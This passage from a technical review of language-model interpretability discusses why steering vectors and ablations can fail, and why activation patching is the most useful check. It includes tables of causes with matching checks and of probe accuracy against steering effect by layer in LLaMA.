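Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a final answer, produced vectors with pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, and each steered the model the wrong way on 29–43% of questions. The thesis concludes that some behaviours aren't well approximated by a single direction. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one layer of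 one model, and all the training prompts used the same underlying questions. Some questions may also be poor tests of the intended behaviour.

### What a failed intervention shows

If steering or removal has no effect, there are several possible reasons, and most of them can be checked:

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer or token | Swap whole activations between matched inputs to find where the output changes |
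| Wrong strength | Test a range of strengths and measure the side effect at each |
| Wrong direction | Try the mean difference and other directions at the same side effect |
| No single direction for all inputs | Compute the directional agreement between pairs |
| Another copy of the information | Remove further directions, and repeat at later layers |
| Wrong output measure | Use a task whose answer depends on the concept |
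| Concept encoded but unused | Becomes more likely as the other explanations fail |

The layer can matter a great deal even when probes work well everywhere. In LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker measured these AUROCs for the best probe, and these steering effects for the mean difference:

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
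| 4 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

Steering along the truthfulness direction clearly changes the model's answers at layer 10 but has only a weak effect at layer 28, so a researcher who tested only layer 28 might conclude that the model encodes truthfulness without using it. A smaller side-effect budget doesn't explain the weak effect, because the budget was larger at layer 28 than at layer 4. The model may have already used the information by layer 28, leaving a trace that probes can read but the last few layers mostly don't use. Steering along the sentiment direction still works at layer 28, perhaps because the sentiment test measures the very next word.

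The choice of direction can be just as misleading. In the experiment on conflicting instructions described earlier, the most accurate of the three probes barely steered the model, while an average of logistic directions had a large effect. Similarly, sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without concept labels, steered poorly in *AxBench*. But *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that they came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the directions.

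Swapping whole activations is the most useful check, because it doesn't depend on the choice of direction. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation of "Chicago is in Canada" with that of "Toronto is in Canada". If this changes the model's judgment but adding the truth direction doesn't, the activation contains something that affects the judgment and that the direction doesn't capture. That could be a different direction, a nonlinear feature, or the name of the city, from which later layers can recompute the answer.

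If the judgment doesn't change, the difference between these two activations has no effect on it at that layer and token. The model may still use the same information elsewhere or for another task, so the claim that a concept is unused applies only to the places and outputs tested. The evidence for that claim is stronger when the concept couldn't have helped during training, as in the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues.
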